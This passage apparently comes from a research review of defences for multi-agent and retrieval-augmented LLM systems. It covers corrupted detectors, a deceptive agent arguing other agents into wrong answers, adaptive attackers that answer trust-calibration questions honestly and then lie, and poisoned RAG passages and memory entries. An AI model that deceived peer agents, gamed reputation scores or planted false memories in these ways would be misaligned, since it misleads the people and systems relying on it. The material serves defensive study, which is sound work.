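4. Otherwise, a fixed rule compares the two leading candidates and chooses the one with the higher trust score, provided that score is above 1. If neither qualifies, the rule abstains.

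The trust score for a flow x is

T(x, y) = distance to the nearest example of any other type / distance to the nearest example of type y

A score above 1 means the flow most resembles known examples of y. In a second version of the defence, a language model receives the scores and makes the decision in step 4.

The table shows accuracy, counting abstentions as errors. The ranges cover tests in which the same detectors stayed corrupted and tests in which the corrupted detectors changed from flow to flow.

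| Method | None corrupted | One | Two | Three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-7B, detectors only | 100% | 64–72% | 29–34% | 7–8% |
| Llama-8B, detectors only | 97% | 50–54% | 16–21% | 0% |
| Majority vote | 100% | 71–72% | 28–31% | 0% |
| Weighted vote with the check as a fifth voter | 100% | 100% | 86–87% | 53–54% |
| Fixed rule with the check | 100% | 100% | 100% | 80–83% |
| Qwen-7B with the check | 100% | 100% | 91–92% | 87–88% |
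| Llama-8B with the check | 100% | 100% | 89–90% | 84% |

With one or two corrupted detectors, the unaided models usually abstained when they did not find the right answer. With three, they adopted the false verdict on 39 to 52% of flows. Their explanations suggest that they were counting tools. When they adopted the false verdict, 95% of their explanations cited the number of tools that agreed, which the attacker controlled. The fixed rule never adopted a false verdict, and its only errors with three corrupted detectors were abstentions.

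The models sometimes adopted the false verdict even when they had the trust score. This happened on 100 flows, 94 of them with Llama. The score favoured the right answer on all 100, yet 91% of the explanations cited the check. In an earlier version of the system, one model wrote that the check supported "benign" for an attack that the score had correctly identified.

The rule only compares two numbers, but the model has to interpret them alongside several detectors that agree on a different verdict. The model seems to have followed the majority and then misread the score as support for that verdict. Extra information made this worse. In one condition, removing a list of the features that had influenced one detector raised Qwen's accuracy from 77% to 96%.

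Zhang later changed the earlier version's prompt to name the type of traffic the check supported, and required the model to repeat that type before deciding. Only two false verdicts remained. In both, Llama repeated the correct type but then rejected it because two detectors agreed with high confidence. Zhang treats the improvement as a hypothesis because the change was a response to failures on the test data.

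The main results make the defence look better than it is, because the independent check was right on every flow and would have scored 100% by itself. When Zhang mislabelled 5 to 30% of the reference examples, the check's accuracy fell to between 90% and 59%. With at most one corrupted detector, the system was then about as inaccurate as the check, and it sometimes overruled four correct detectors. Counting the check as a fifth vote instead kept accuracy at 98% or more in these cases. With two or three corrupted detectors, testing the candidates against the check worked better than voting. A developer therefore has to decide whether the detectors or the check are more likely to fail.

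The corruption was not an adaptive attack. The largest model had 14 billion parameters, so stronger models may interpret the score better. The defence takes little compute when little is wrong. It called the language model for 0.7% of clean flows, 54% of flows with one corrupted detector and all flows with two or more. In the length-check example, a test with an overlong packet could be the independent check on the auditors' verdicts.

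### One deceptive agent in a network

Agents that read each other's answers before deciding are no longer independent. *This Is Your Doge, If It Please You* (Wolf, Yoon and Bogunovic, 2025) studied a network in which three agents answer a question, three more read and refine those answers, and a final model, the aggregator, combines the results. The questions were about a long passage. Each of the six agents saw only part of it, and the aggregator saw none.

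In the most severe case that Wolf and colleagues found, one deceptive agent in the second layer reduced the network's accuracy from 92.8% to 44.3%, close to the 37.9% the aggregator scored with no help. When every agent had the whole passage and the aggregator was Llama-3.1-70B instead of a Mixtral model, one deceptive agent lowered accuracy from 97.4% to 87.8%. The researchers had told the honest agents the right answers, so the test measured only how well the deceptive agent could argue against them.

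Wolf and colleagues tried several defences on the worst case. In one, the aggregator answers once for each non-empty subset of the second-layer responses, and the majority answer wins. This raised accuracy to 61%. With three responses, four of the seven subsets include the deceptive one, which may explain why the gain was modest.

Another defence represents the meaning of each response numerically, groups the responses into two clusters and discards the smaller one. This raised accuracy to 82%, but if an attacker controlled two of the three responses, the defence would probably discard the honest one. Telling the aggregator about the clusters without removing any responses raised accuracy to only 55%, so this is another case where acting on a warning in code worked better than passing it to the model.

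Discussion over several rounds gives a persistent agent more opportunities to persuade the others. Abedini, Mavali and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Trust Stubborn Neighbors*, model this with an equation from social science:

bᵢ(t + 1) = γᵢsᵢ + (1 − γᵢ)[αᵢbᵢ(t) + (1 − αᵢ) Σⱼ wᵢⱼbⱼ(t)]

In each round, agent i updates its belief b by combining its original belief s, its current belief and its neighbours' beliefs. The agent's attachment to its original belief is γ, its reluctance to change its current belief is α, and the weight it gives each neighbour is w. If the honest agents have no attachment to their original beliefs (γ = 0), each round moves them towards any neighbour whose belief never changes, so one such agent will eventually bring the whole network to its belief, even if the others give it little weight.

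If honest agents keep some attachment to their original beliefs, the attacker's influence depends on its position in the network. Suppose one of six agents is an attacker, and each honest agent gives its original belief as much weight as all its peers combined. The formulas that Abedini and colleagues derive give the attacker 58% of the influence on the final average belief if it sits at the hub through which all messages pass. Its share is 31% if every agent talks to every other, and 23% if it can talk only to the hub.

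Experiments with six language models gave the same order. In each network of six agents, one agent defended a randomly chosen wrong answer for ten rounds. It changed correct answers to wrong ones in 65% of cases when it was at the hub, 33% in a fully connected network and 24% when it was at the edge. An orchestrator that relays every verdict in a pipeline is a hub. Removing the attacker may not undo the damage, since *When Truth Is Distributed* (2026) found that honest agents could go on repeating a deceiver's false evidence after the deceiver had left.

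### Weighting sources by past reliability

If sources are independent and each source's accuracy a is known, the best weight for its vote is ln(a / (1 − a)). A source that is right 99% of the time gets a weight of 4.6, and one that is right 90% of the time gets 2.2. The first source therefore outweighs two of the second kind, which is useful normally but lets an attacker who takes over the first source outvote the other two.

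Reliability estimates can also favour colluding sources. An earlier version of Zhang's system estimated accuracy partly from how often the detectors agreed. When the same two detectors stayed corrupted, their agreement made them look reliable. The fixed rule was then 77% accurate, compared with 100% when the detectors had equal votes.

Zhou and colleagues had models learn reliability from a history of answers. Abedini and colleagues instead measured it with questions whose answers the system's owner already knew. The owner attached a trust score to each agent's messages and told the other agents to follow the most trusted view instead of the majority. In the warm-up version, ten questions at the start fixed each agent's score. In the sparse version, the owner updated the scores using a random 20% of the main questions. The adaptive attacker answered the warm-up questions correctly, then began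 lying.

| Attacker and defence | Ministral 14B | Qwen3-235B | GPT-5 mini | GPT-OSS-120B | MiniMax M2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, none | 49% | 22% | 19% | 9% | 10% |
| Ordinary, sparse | 35% | 5% | 2% | 2% | 16% |
| Ordinary, warm-up | 21% | 3% | 2% | 2% | 5% |
| Adaptive, warm-up | 78% | 61% | 83% | 95% | 46% |
| Adaptive, both | 36% | 8% | 35% | 15% | 17% |

The table shows how often the attacker changed a correct answer to a wrong one. Trust scores usually reduced the attacker's success, but when the scores were fixed, the adaptive attacker succeeded far more often than with no defence. Continuing to update the scores recovered much of the loss, although three of the five models still did worse than without trust scores.

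Even a continually updated reputation score may miss an attacker who lies about only one important decision. *Norm Enforcement for AI Agents* (2026) describes a score of (2 + v) / (3 + v + f), where v and f are the numbers of an agent's reports verified as true and false. An agent with 97 true reports scores 99%. One false report lowers this only to 98%, and by then the vulnerable code may be in the product. *MiniRep* (2026) gives the example of a ten-agent debate in which three malicious agents with good records outvote seven honest ones.

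Weighting votes by the senders' stated confidence is even easier to exploit. *Robust Multi-Agent LLMs under Byzantine Faults* (2026) points out that this method relies on attackers to report their confidence honestly.

### Voting over random subsets of the evidence

A single model can also produce several votes, each based on different evidence. *ShieldRAG* (2026) explains that RobustRAG has a model read each retrieved passage separately and then combines the answers, so that one poisoned passage can't influence how the model reads the others. This supports a certificate, a mathematical limit on the damage from a given number of poisoned passages. Even so, in *Logic Hijacking of RAG* (2026), one poisoned document produced the attacker's answer for 20 to 43% of questions with this kind of defence, depending on the dataset.

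Sharma (2026), in *SMSR*, adapts the idea to an agent's long-term memory, where an attacker may keep adding entries. SMSR first discards unsigned entries, but a legitimate user can still plant a false one with a valid signature. To limit the effect of such entries, SMSR follows these steps:

1. Retrieve the 20 signed entries most relevant to the question.
2. Choose five of them at random and have the model answer from those alone.
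3. Repeat this until there are five answers, drawing a new random sample from the same 20 entries each time.
4. Have a second model, the judge, label each answer as correct, malicious or neither.
5. Return an answer with the most common label.

If t of the m retrieved entries are false and each sample contains k entries, the chance that a sample includes at least one false entry is

p = 1 − C(m − t, k) / C(m, k)

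where C(m, k) is the number of ways to choose k entries from m. With one false entry among 20 and samples of five, p is 25%. Sharma assumes the worst, that every such sample produces the attacker's answer, and that the attacker needs three of the five votes. The chance of this is

10p³(1 − p)² + 5p⁴(1 − p) + p⁵ = 10.4%

| False entries among those retrieved | Certified limit | Attack success in tests |
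|---|---|---|
| 1 of 20 | 10.4% | 8.0% |
| 2 of 20 | 40.2% | not tested |
| 3 of 20 | 68.4% | not tested |
| 1 of 11 | 41.5% | 37.8% |
| 3 of 13 | 94.5% | 92.7% |

The defence therefore works only if another measure, such as a cap on how much each user can write, keeps false entries rare. To keep the certified limit at 10% or less, the system must retrieve at least 21 relevant entries for one false entry, 39 for two and 57 for three. In a more realistic test, the attacker could only talk to the agent, which then wrote the false entry into its own memory. SMSR reduced the attack's success rate from 65.3% to 5.3%.

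The vote depends on a judge that can recognise false answers, which is a demanding assumption. The tests used an invented company's policies, and a judge could hardly recognise a false spending limit without knowing the real one, in which case the system wouldn't need the vote. Counting identical answers can't replace the judge, because false answers tend to repeat the same claim while honest ones vary in wording. In a small test on the same sets of answers, the attack succeeded in 14 of 15 scenarios when code counted identical text and in two when it counted the judge's labels.

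The proof also has a gap, because with three possible labels, two malicious answers could tie with two others, and the published procedure includes no rule for breaking the tie.

SMSR needs ten model calls for each question, five to answer and five to judge, instead of one. The agent answered 85% of ordinary questions correctly with the full defence and 90% without it. Each condition seems to have had only about 20 questions, so this is a difference of one answer. A simpler defence compares the agent's answer with one given without memory, and uses the one without memory if they differ. It let 3.8% of attacks succeed. It has no certificate, and it would probably discard true company policies that the model could know only from memory.
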